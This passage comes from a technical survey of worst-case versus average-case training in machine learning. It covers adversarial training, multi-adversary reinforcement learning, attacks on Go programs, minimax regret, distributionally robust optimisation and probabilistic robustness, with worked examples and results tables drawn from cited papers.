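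In the formula above, $L_{\max}$ and $G_A$ rose together and their difference barely changed, so nothing in the objective pushed training to undo the damage. This doesn't fit perfectly with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, where accuracy under the training attack doubled, so the collapse seemed to help the network a lot. In both accounts, the training loss doesn't show that anything is wrong.

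Pan's fix is to test the network after each epoch with ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images, and to replace the weights with their running average if accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best level. Two of four runs collapsed without this check and none did with it. The method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training, in about half the time. Pan notes that, with only four runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. In one run, a 10-point threshold triggered the replacement an epoch too late, and robust accuracy ended at 7.9% instead of 50.6%. The fix also fails for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts along with the weights.

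### One opponent, or several

In reinforcement learning, a policy can overfit to the behavior of a single learned adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. Suppose the robot scores 10 if it leans into the wind, 8 if it stays upright and 0 if it leans the wrong way. Against an adversary that always blows from the north, the robot does best by leaning north, but that policy scores 0 when the wind comes from the south. If both winds are equally likely, leaning either way averages 5 and staying upright scores 8, so the robot learns to stay upright.

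Vinitsky and colleagues' method, RAP, trains several adversaries from different random starting weights and draws one for each episode. The adversaries add small disturbances to the robot's actions. To test for overfitting, the researchers made policies face adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while policies trained against three still did well.

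This is good evidence of overfitting, but a harder test is possible. The adversaries came from other runs, so none had learned to exploit the policy it now faced. Those from runs with three adversaries might also have been weaker, since each had trained less. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore also tested the policies with changed friction on different parts of the robot's body. The table gives average rewards over eight such tests and ten training runs.

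| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

Training against several adversaries clearly beat training against one on Hopper and HalfCheetah but made almost no difference on Ant. Random variation did best on Hopper and Ant, but these tests suited it better because the adversaries never changed the robot's mass or friction in training.

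On HalfCheetah, however, randomisation did much worse than training with no disturbance. Even on its own training range, it averaged 3,864, while the policy trained only on normal physics averaged 5,659. The range multiplied friction by 0.1 to 0.9, so the robot never experienced normal friction, and the policy learned to do well on very slippery floors at the expense of less slippery ones. The undisturbed policy would have scored higher on the randomisation objective, so the fault lay with the optimiser, which failed to find a policy that good. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, randomisation produced the most robust policy. Average-case training can therefore also get stuck on a poor policy, and Vinitsky and colleagues' adversaries didn't depend on choosing the friction range well.

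A policy can also seem robust because it was tested against too few attackers, none of them tuned to it. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained attackers that alter what a simulated robot observes. The training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one policy often produced weak ones against another. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per policy, while earlier papers typically used 30 to 200.

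### Changes the adversary was never allowed to make

Even a perfect inner adversary covers only its own uncertainty set. The usual $\ell_\infty$ limit caps each change separately, whereas an $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of the changes' sizes and an $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of their squares. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an $\ell_1$ limit of 10 can change ten values from 0 to 1, which an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 does not allow.

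Networks trained under one limit on how an attacker can change the input often do badly under another. Across ten networks from RobustBench, *Auto-ART* found that accuracy under the most damaging type of limit was 23.5 points lower on average than under $\ell_\infty$ alone. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) tested 30 defences, and one network trained for $\ell_\infty$ attacks ranked first against them but in the bottom half against every other type. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) went beyond such limits with four new kinds of attack on ImageNet classifiers, and found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

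A better search for the worst $\ell_\infty$ change fixes catastrophic overfitting, which is a failure on changes inside the allowed set, but it wouldn't fix failures on changes outside that set.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a well-known weakness in which an adversary leads it to form a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. The adversary that first learned this "cyclic" attack beat KataGo in 97% of games, although it loses to human amateurs. KataGo has this weakness even though Go looks like a favourable setting for adversarial training, because the best programs play far better than people and an opponent can attack only through legal moves.

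Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added hand-made cyclic positions to a small share of the program's training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the current program and the program then learned to beat that adversary. For the third, they trained a program with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, to check whether the convolutional design was at fault. In the table, search is the number of positions the defending program examines per move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64.

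| Defence | New attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

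The defences made attacks harder but did not make them rare. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program it beat, although further training never raised its win rate above 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions.

Each new program in the nine rounds quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary, and it still beat the earlier ones, so it hadn't forgotten how to counter them. But it didn't generalise from the few variants of the cyclic attack it had learned to handle, and the next adversary found another that worked. To a human player, the variants differ only in minor ways, such as the shape of the stones inside the ring.

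### A narrow sample that moves

In all these cases the model trains on only a small part of the uncertainty set. FGSM produces one altered version of each image, a single adversary produces one style of disturbance, and each round of Go training includes only a few shapes of ring. Refusal training has the same problem when every harmful request in the training data is a plainly worded English sentence.

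The sample also depends on the learner. FGSM follows the network's own gradient, so a change in the network's weights can lead the attack to harmless inputs. A learned opponent switches to new attacks when its old ones stop working, and the learner may then lose its defence against the old ones. In Go, the learner kept that defence but was still unprepared for the next attack. R2D2's chatbot likewise resisted a fixed set of attacks much better than newly generated ones. Random variation can also be too narrow, but the learner can't influence which cases it gets. This probably helps explain why randomisation beat RARL, which uses a single adversary, on three of five robots.

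Overfitting to the adversary can't explain every reversal. A model can't easily score well on group DRO's objective while doing badly on one group, so there must be other causes when group DRO performs only as well as balancing.

### Do more varied adversaries help?

Variety helps when the training adversaries differ in ways that matter at test time. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (2021) tested CIFAR-10 networks on several attacks that none of the $l_p$ limits used in training describes. Training under several limits is still a worst-case method, but with a wider uncertainty set. Networks trained this way withstood all the attacks on almost twice as many images as the best network trained without such a mix, and lost only a little clean accuracy.

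Robustness to several types of attack at once is still low, however. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a network that withstands all three types ($\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$) on 18.2% of CIFAR-100 images, up from about 15–16% for two earlier methods. Training on more types of attack can also weaken the defence against the original one. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, a network trained on all three types ranked near the top under $\ell_1$ but only 15th under $\ell_\infty$.

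Robustness to some attacks seems to conflict directly with robustness to others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) took a network that was robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and trained it further on one of 21 attack types at a time. Training on most "semantic" attacks, such as shifts in colour, tended to reduce robustness to small pixel changes, although training on small pixel changes helped against most semantic attacks. Part of the loss may be ordinary forgetting, because the network was trained on only one attack at a time.

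More adversaries also have to share the same training budget. On the hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues found that robustness rose with up to three adversaries and then began to fall, probably because each adversary got fewer training steps. Variety also doesn't replace a strong search, since PGD worked just as well when it used only the corners of the allowed set.

Another approach is to make the model respond more evenly, so that it matters less which attacks training included. Like GradAlign, *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) adds a penalty to adversarial training, in this case on how much the model varies across the allowed changes to an image. This improved robustness to unseen attacks on several image datasets.

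Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because defending against any fixed attack took little computation. But over their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so a much larger collection would require a more efficient way to find new attacks.

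## When does the worst case ask for the wrong thing?

A worst-case objective can fail even with a perfect optimiser, because its exact solution may not be what the designer wants. If the uncertainty set includes impossible tasks, every policy can have the same worst case, so training has nothing to improve. For some forms of DRO, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is also the one with the lowest average error. Mislabelled examples can dominate a loss that counts only the hardest cases, and training against too wide a set lowers ordinary performance to guard against events that never happen. Most remedies that worked keep a worst-case objective but use a better measure of failure or a narrower set.

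### Mazes that nobody can solve

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. In one experiment, an adversary collected the mazes where the mouse earned the lowest return and used them for training. Walls made the cheese unreachable in about 18% of ordinary training mazes, but in around 80% of the adversary's collection under most settings. The resulting policies did badly everywhere, even in ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this is mainly because a mouse that never reaches the cheese gets no reward to learn from.

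If one maze in the set is impossible, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so a policy that finds the cheese in all the other mazes ties with one that never moves. A better optimiser wouldn't help, because the two policies are equally good under the objective. Hard but solvable mazes cause a milder version of this problem. If the best possible return is 0.2 in one maze and 1.0 in another, a policy that scores 0.2 in both already has the best possible worst case.

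The usual remedy is to measure regret instead of return. A policy's regret in an environment $u$ is the gap between the best possible return there and its own:

$$G(\pi,u) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',u) - J(\pi,u).$$

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose highest regret is lowest. The table compares two policies in an open maze and a blocked one.

| | Return, open | Return, blocked | Lowest return | Regret, open | Regret, blocked | Highest regret |
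|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cheese if it can | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both policies have the same lowest return, but regret distinguishes them. Even the best policy scores zero in the blocked maze, so regret there is zero and an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing that maze.

### Regret against random levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a regret objective could stop a policy from learning the wrong goal. In most of their training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so a mouse could do well by running to the corner and ignoring the cheese. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of mazes and returns range from 0 to 1. Ignoring the cheese then lowers average return by at most 0.01, a loss so small that an imperfect optimiser may never correct it. The highest regret can still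 be close to 1, because an adversary can choose one of the rare mazes every time.

With domain randomisation, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10% of the training mazes. All the regret-based methods worked when that share was 1%, and some worked when it was lower. In a second task, where the mouse could learn to look for a dish instead of the cheese, domain randomisation worked once about 1% of the mazes distinguished the two goals. Regret-based training took about twice as long for the same number of steps, but the extra time doesn't explain its advantage. When mazes that distinguished the goals were very rare in the second task, domain randomisation did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

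The result reversed in a third task, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. Domain randomisation beat a version of ACCEL, which keeps high-regret levels and edits them to make new ones. Designers seldom know the best possible return, so this version estimated regret using the highest return the mouse had earned so far on each level. The mouse rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret there was too low. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best return exactly, ACCEL was very robust in all three tasks.

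Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that two common estimates of regret were unreliable in a robot navigation task. Neither consistently picked out the levels a robot could solve only some of the time, and both often favoured levels it had already mastered. With several robots, the leading regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels. Exact regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute it. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the estimates were unreliable because the robots saw too little of their surroundings to predict their own returns.

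Their alternative scores each level by its "learnability", $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current policy's success rate. The score is 0 for impossible and fully mastered levels, 0.09 at a 90% success rate, and 0.25 at 50%. By default, the method tries the policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels. It beat random levels and the regret-based methods on four tasks. Rutherford and colleagues measured success on the worst few percent of 10,000 solvable levels, so the regret-based methods lost on worst-case performance itself. In the task with several robots, however, every method got the same number of policy updates, and the new method used extra computation for its trial runs. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also chooses its training levels by learnability, citing these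 results.

### A penalty for impossible tasks

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, keep the ordinary return but penalise the adversary for choosing an impossible environment. The designer sets a benchmark $b$, and an environment counts as feasible if some policy can earn at least $b$ there. In their method, FARR, the adversary minimises

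$$J_b(\pi,u) = \begin{cases} J(\pi,u) & \text{if } \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',u) \ge b, \\ C & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a large positive number, so an infeasible choice always hurts the adversary.

The simplest test, Lava World, is a small platform surrounded by lava, with a goal that the agent can't see. The agent loses 1 point for every step before it reaches the goal, for up to 20 steps, and 15 points if it steps into the lava. The adversary may put the goal in the lava, where the agent can't reach it safely. An agent that searches the platform for such a goal loses 20 points, so jumping into the lava at once is better. The minimax agent learned to do this. The agent trained by domain randomisation did too, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava.

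Training on regret did better but still didn't give the best worst-case result on reachable goals. The scoring may be why. When the goal is in the lava, an agent that searches until time runs out loses about 5 points more than one that jumps, so its regret is about 5. An unsolvable level has no effect on regret training only if every policy does equally badly on it. FARR, with a benchmark of −10, excluded the lava goals and produced an agent that searched the platform.

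Lanier and colleagues also let adversaries push three simulated robots sideways, with three benchmarks for each robot. Minimax training consistently failed because the adversary chose pushes that no policy could withstand. Domain randomisation and regret were robust across the feasible pushes in only a few cases, while FARR was robust at all the benchmarks. The comparison somewhat favoured FARR, because it had trained with the same benchmark used in the tests, while the other methods had no information about that benchmark. FARR also has to train a separate policy to estimate whether each environment the adversary proposes is feasible. This is manageable when two numbers describe the pushes, but it would be much harder with thousands of possible warehouse layouts.

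None of this shows that averaging is better. Random goals failed in Lava World too, and both minimax regret and FARR still optimise for a worst case. Ordinary minimax can also work well when every environment in the set is solvable, as M2TD3 did on the simulated robots with uncertain physics.

### When the worst-case classifier is the average-case one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied DRO over every reweighting of the data within a fixed statistical distance. They proved that the worst-case and average-case objectives rank classifiers in the same order if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

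CVaR gives an easy example. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the adversary can give each case at most four times its normal weight, and it does the most damage by putting the extra weight on errors. A classifier with an average error of 10% therefore has a worst-case error of 40%, and one with an average error of 20% has a worst-case error of 80%. Choosing between two classifiers by worst-case error under this kind of reweighting is the same as choosing by average error, unless both have a worst-case error of 100%.

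Networks are trained with smoother losses, such as cross-entropy, so Hu and colleagues also proved a version for these. It assumes that the model can represent any function and that the training distribution is fully known. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain set of symptoms have a disease. If the model rates "ill" as more likely, its losses are highest on the other 30%, so the adversary gives those patients more weight. This can make the model less confident, but it can't reverse the answer, because if the model rated "healthy" as more likely, the ill patients would have the higher losses and get the extra weight. The worst-case classifier can therefore give the same answers as the best average-case one.

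With limited data and an ordinary network, the worst-case and average-case solutions can differ. Hu and colleagues show that, for models with a single output, any point where DRO training can settle is also a point where average-case training can settle if it uses a steeper loss, one that reacts more strongly to large errors. They argue that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification, because it makes the model more sensitive to outliers without protecting it against a change in the data.

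The experiments used linear classifiers on eight datasets. The last three columns of the table show the error under the most damaging class mix within a set distance of the training mix.

| Error, in percent | Average: ERM | Average: DRO, any reweighting | Average: DRO, class mix only | Worst mix: ERM | Worst mix: DRO, any reweighting | Worst mix: DRO, class mix only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
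| Adult (incomes) | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter (printed letters) | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| Satimage (satellite images) | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

DRO over any reweighting had a higher average error than ERM on all eight datasets. By the first theorem, its error rate in the worst case it was designed for must also have been no lower than ERM's. The version whose adversary could change only the mix of classes had a lower worst-mix error than ERM on seven datasets and tied on Satimage. The equivalence results don't apply to this version, because its adversary must give all the cases in a class the same weight and so can't pick out the errors. Group DRO restricts its adversary in the same way. The results also don't rule out a benefit from DRO in predicting quantities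 such as prices, where the training loss is often the one that matters in use.

### Reweighting data that the model already fits

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* gives a different reason why a worst-case objective may change nothing. It covers any method that trains on a weighted sum of the losses, whether the weights are fixed, as in balancing, or change during training, as in group DRO. For a linear model with squared loss, each update is

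$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i q_{i,t}\; x_i\,\big(\langle\theta_t, x_i\rangle - y_i\big),$$

where $q_{i,t}$ is the weight on example $i$ at step $t$. Every update is a combination of the training inputs $x_i$, so the weights can affect only how far the model moves along each input.

Suppose a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and is trained on two examples. The first has input (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the second has input (0, 1, 0) and target 2. The third parameter stays at zero because its input is always zero, and the first two must reach 1 and 2 to fit the data. Weighting the examples 0.9 and 0.1 makes the model fit the first one sooner, but it still ends at (1, 2, 0), as it would with equal weights. Reweighting leaves the final parameters unchanged whenever the inputs are linearly independent and training brings every loss to zero. In a test with six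 images of digits, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

The proof for neural networks needs stronger assumptions. The network must be so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model, training must continue for a very long time, and the weight on every example must settle at a positive value. CVaR may not meet the last condition, since it gives most examples no weight at any given moment. For classification with the logistic loss, the result without regularisation covers only linear models, which end up with the same decision boundary however the examples are weighted.

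A penalty on the model's parameters can make the weights matter, but only if it is strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training data closely. With squared loss, if the final training loss is below $\epsilon$, a wide network's predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This fits the experiments on birds and celebrities, where group DRO needed strong regularisation or early stopping to beat ERM clearly.

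The argument applies to both group DRO and balancing by reweighting, so it isn't a reason to prefer reweighting. It doesn't apply to subsampling, because discarding examples changes which data the model has to fit. That may be why subsampling depended much less on early stopping or a strong penalty in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. When training stops before the model fits all the training data, the choice of weights can matter a great deal, as group DRO's lead on MultiNLI shows.

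### One wrong label

CVaR concentrates on the cases with the highest loss, and a mislabelled example often has the highest loss. Suppose one of 100 training examples is mislabelled. Model 1 gives the wrong label a probability of 0.001, so its cross-entropy loss on that example is 6.9. Model 2 has partly learned the wrong label and does worse on everything else.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
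| Loss on the mislabelled example | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Loss on each of 4 hard, correctly labelled examples | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Loss on each of the other 95 examples | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean loss | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1.78 | 1.42 |
| CVaR after dropping the highest loss | 0.42 | 1.01 |

Model 2 has the lower CVaR, although it does worse on all 99 correctly labeled examples. The single mislabeled example accounts for 78% of model 1's CVaR, compared with 38% of its mean loss.

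The last row is the idea behind *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021), a method for data with outliers. In each batch, it discards the small fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses and applies CVaR, or another form of DRO, to the rest, so training concentrates on the hardest examples that remain.

Zhai and colleagues first checked that outliers were the problem. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend, two forms of DRO had lower and less stable accuracy than ERM, even though their losses fell steadily on both training and test data. That makes poor optimisation an unlikely cause. When the researchers removed the 1,000 examples that ERM fitted worst, about a fifth of the data, DRO became accurate and stable. This alone is weak evidence, because removing the hardest examples also makes the task easier. More convincingly, when they then flipped 20%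 of the remaining labels at random, ERM got only slightly worse, while both forms of DRO got much worse.

| Worst-group accuracy | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

DORO improved on plain CVaR on all three datasets, though by less than a point on COMPAS. As with most methods in this area, Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose the final models, and none of the label-free rules they tried was satisfactory.

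DORO filters examples by loss alone, so it can't distinguish a wrong label from a rare case when both have high losses. If the group that needs protection is 1% of the data and has the highest losses, discarding the top 1% removes exactly that group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest when DORO discarded about 0.5% of the examples and fell when it discarded many more. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also notes that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. The idea has still spread to other work, such as *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), which adds a similar filter to its own version of DRO.

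Some label noise is not a good enough reason to avoid worst-case training altogether. Plain CVaR beat ERM by more than 12 points on CelebA, whose labels contain errors. Group DRO should be less sensitive than CVaR to single wrong labels, because it averages the losses within each group. One wrong label among the 56 waterbirds on land gets less than 2% of that group's weight.

### Paying for events that don't happen

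Suppose a delivery robot can move fast or carefully. On dry ground the fast policy scores 10 and the careful one 8. On ice the robot falls if it moves fast and scores −30, while the careful policy scores 6. Under a worst-case objective that includes ice, the careful policy is always optimal. If the robot works indoors, where there is never any ice, that policy scores 2 points less per episode than the fast one and prevents no falls. Under an average-case objective that uses the true frequency of ice, the careful policy is optimal only if ice occurs in more than one episode in 19.

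The careful policy can be defended because designers often don't know how common ice will be. It never does more than 2 points worse than the fast policy, while the fast policy can do 36 points worse than the careful one. Accepting a small, known loss to avoid a large, uncertain one can be sensible, as it is with insurance. The case is weaker when the known loss is large or the designer has good reason to rule out the worst case.

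For CVaR, a smaller $\alpha$ means a wider set. Guaranteeing protection for an unknown group requires $\alpha$ to be no larger than the group's share of the data. The smallest group in Zhai and colleagues' version of CelebA is about 0.8% of the images, so the adversary must be able to give an image 125 times its normal weight. All their methods had their best worst-group accuracy at a much larger $\alpha$, where the set is too narrow to guarantee protection for that group. For DORO, the best $\alpha$ was 0.25, which allows only four times the normal weight.

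Knowledge about the problem can narrow the set of possibilities that a worst-case objective considers without giving up the guarantee. *Learning from Interval Targets* (Pukdee, Ke and Gupta, 2025) studies prediction when the training data gives only a range for each correct value, as can happen with bond prices. A simple min-max method assumes the true value could be anywhere in its range. With absolute error, this amounts to training on the midpoints.

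Suppose three identical bonds all have a true price of 100, and the data gives their ranges as 90 to 100, 100 to 180 and 95 to 185. The midpoints are 95, 140 and 140, so the single price with the lowest total worst-case error is 140, which is 40 too high. But identical bonds must have the same price, and only 100 lies in all three ranges. If the adversary must give all three bonds the same price, the min-max answer is 100, which is correct. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the gap between the two methods can be arbitrarily large.

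In the experiments, the simple min-max method did best when the true values were near the middle of their ranges. When the ranges varied at random in size and position, the best methods generally either penalised only predictions outside the range or trained on the predictions of several models that fitted the ranges.

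## Do objectives between average and worst case do better?

Objectives between the average and the worst case have often improved clean accuracy by a few points, but none has clearly beaten both extremes. Training for robustness to most random changes keeps clean accuracy high but gives almost no protection against an attacker, and plain training on random noise may work just as well. Two other compromises still search for attacks during training. One limits the ordinary loss, and the other gives the attacker and the network different losses. Both did slightly better than standard adversarial training in their original tests, but a fixed penalty or early stopping gave much of the same benefit.

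Three of these methods come from overlapping teams, and Robey presents them together in the dissertation. Tests by other researchers therefore matter a lot, but there are few.

### Tilting the average

The simplest compromise gives more weight to changes that produce a high loss. If $\delta$ is a random change to an image $x$, the tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[e^{\,t\,\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)}\big].$$

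As $t$ approaches 0 this becomes the average loss, and as $t$ grows it approaches the maximum. The same log-sum-exp is used to smooth a maximum for easier optimisation, but here $t$ sets how much weight the objective puts on high losses.

Suppose 99% of the changes to an image give a loss of 0.1 and the other 1% give a loss of 3.

| Tilt $t$ | Share of the gradient's weight on the bad 1% | Tilted loss |
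|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (plain average) | 1% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 77% | 0.83 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 2.08 |

As $t$ rises from 1 to 2, the bad changes go from having little effect on the objective to mostly determining it. If every loss were twice as large, this shift would happen between $t=0.5$ and $t=1$. A designer therefore can't tell from $t$ alone how robust the network will be.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a norm instead:

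$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

This is the average loss when $q=1$, and it approaches the maximum as $q$ grows. In the example, the bad 1% gets 23% of the weight at $q=2$ and over 99% at $q=4$.

Both objectives are hard to estimate from a few random draws, which tend to miss the worst cases just as small batches do. Rice and colleagues instead sample changes with probability proportional to $\ell^s$, raise $s$ gradually from 0 to $q$, and take the geometric mean of the losses they find. This gives much better estimates than random sampling, but each estimate takes many passes through the network, so they use it mainly to measure robustness and only briefly explore training with it.

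In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained networks with both objectives and measured the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes to the image. The share was 76.5% for the tilted loss, 74.8% for the norm and 79.2% for ordinary training. They chose $t$ and $q$ by cross-validation, but the two objectives were baselines for their own method, so other researchers might get better results with them.

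### Allowing a few failures

Their own method replaces the tilt with a tolerance $\rho$ that has a plain meaning. A network is probabilistically robust on an image if it gives the right answer for all but a fraction $\rho$ of the allowed changes. For a general loss, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min\big\{u : \Pr_{\delta}\big(\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y) > u\big) \le \rho\big\}\Big].$$

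The objective is to minimize, on average, the lowest level $u$ that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction $\rho$ of the changes. With $\rho = 0$, this is essentially the worst case.

Tolerating failures on a small fraction of perturbations can make the problem far easier, because in high dimensions most random changes are nearly harmless. Suppose two equally common classes form bell-shaped clouds in 3,072 dimensions, each centred two standard deviations from the boundary between them. The best ordinary classifier gets 2.3% of points wrong. An attacker who can move any point by one standard deviation raises the error to 15.9%. But a random move of up to that length goes mostly in irrelevant directions, and 99% of such moves bring the point less than 0.042 standard deviations closer to the boundary. If a point counts as an error only when more than 1% of these random moves put it on the wrong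 side of the boundary, the error is about 2.5%.

Robey and colleagues prove that, for two such clouds and any fixed tolerance above zero, the extra error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. It doesn't shrink when the tolerance is zero. When the classes are equally common, the best classifier is the same under all three objectives and only the way of counting errors differs, so the extra error isn't a loss of clean accuracy. When one class is rarer, the worst-case objective moves the boundary and lowers clean accuracy.

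They also prove that a tolerance can reduce the amount of data needed. For a family of classifiers constructed for the proof, the number of examples needed for worst-case learning grows with $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$. If $\rho_0$ is one in a million, the logarithm is about 20. With any tolerance between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$, a fixed number of examples is enough, as in ordinary learning. Earlier researchers had found other families for which no amount of data is enough for worst-case learning.

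The advantage doesn't apply to every family of classifiers. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) shows that some families that are learnable in the ordinary sense aren't learnable under probabilistic robustness if the learner has to choose a classifier from the family. They become learnable if the learner only has to match how well the family's best classifier does at a slightly stricter tolerance.

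### Training on the worst few percent

The exact objective is difficult to optimise, so Robey and colleagues train on CVaR, taken over the random changes to each image:

1. Draw a set of random changes to an image and compute the loss on each.
2. Adjust a threshold for that image until about a fraction $\rho$ of the losses are above it, using fresh draws at each adjustment.
3. Update the network to reduce the losses above the threshold.

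This needs no attack search, and the threshold is easy to find because that part of the problem is convex. But CVaR includes the rare failures that the original objective leaves out. Suppose 98 of 100 changes have a loss of 0.1, two have a loss of 5, and $\rho$ is 5%. The original objective is then 0.1, while CVaR is 2.06. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) analyses the connection between the two objectives and proposes a modified original objective.

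On CIFAR-10, the network trained with CVaR had 93.8% clean accuracy, close to the 94.4% of ordinary training. It classified 88.6% of test images correctly under at least 99% of random changes, nearly six points more than any other method tested. But its accuracy under a PGD attack was 0.71%, compared with 47.1% for adversarial training, so CVaR is a good objective only if nobody will attack the network.

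### The winner depends on which images count

The main later test is *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 networks by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025). They conclude that adversarial training usually produces better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it, and suggest that there may be little practical need for those methods.

However, the two papers measure different things. Robey and colleagues count all test images, so an image that the network misclassifies before any perturbation is a failure. *PRBench* leaves those images out, because a network that reliably gives a wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. But leaving them out also removes the penalty for low clean accuracy, which is the main drawback of adversarial training.

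In the table, an image is "reliable" if the network is right for at least 99% of random changes to it. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the changes are about 8/255, the usual size. Multiplying or dividing by clean accuracy converts each paper's figures to the other's measure, assuming that the network also gets every reliable image right before it is changed.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Reliable, of all images | Reliable, of images first classified correctly |
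|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues: ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 83.9% |
| Robey and colleagues: random noise | 94.2% | 79.2% | 84.1% |
| Robey and colleagues: adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 97.6% |
| Robey and colleagues: CVaR | 93.8% | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| *PRBench*: ordinary | 94.9% | 85.2% | 89.8% |
| *PRBench*: random noise | 94.2% | 89.4% | 94.9% |
| *PRBench*: adversarial | 83.8% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
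| *PRBench*: CVaR | 89.9% | 83.2% | 92.6% |

In both papers, adversarial training wins if only correctly classified images count and loses if all images count. The first measure suits a designer who wants to know how stable a network's correct answers are, and the second suits one who wants as many correct answers as possible.

The table is less favourable to CVaR than the original paper was. In *PRBench*, plain training on random noise was more reliable than CVaR under either measure. It took 3 seconds per pass through the data, while adversarial training took 30 and CVaR took 61. The CVaR network's lower clean accuracy suggests that the benchmark used a stricter tolerance than the original experiment, and a looser one might have done better. Still, the simplest average-case method has the highest share of reliable images in the benchmark's half of the table.

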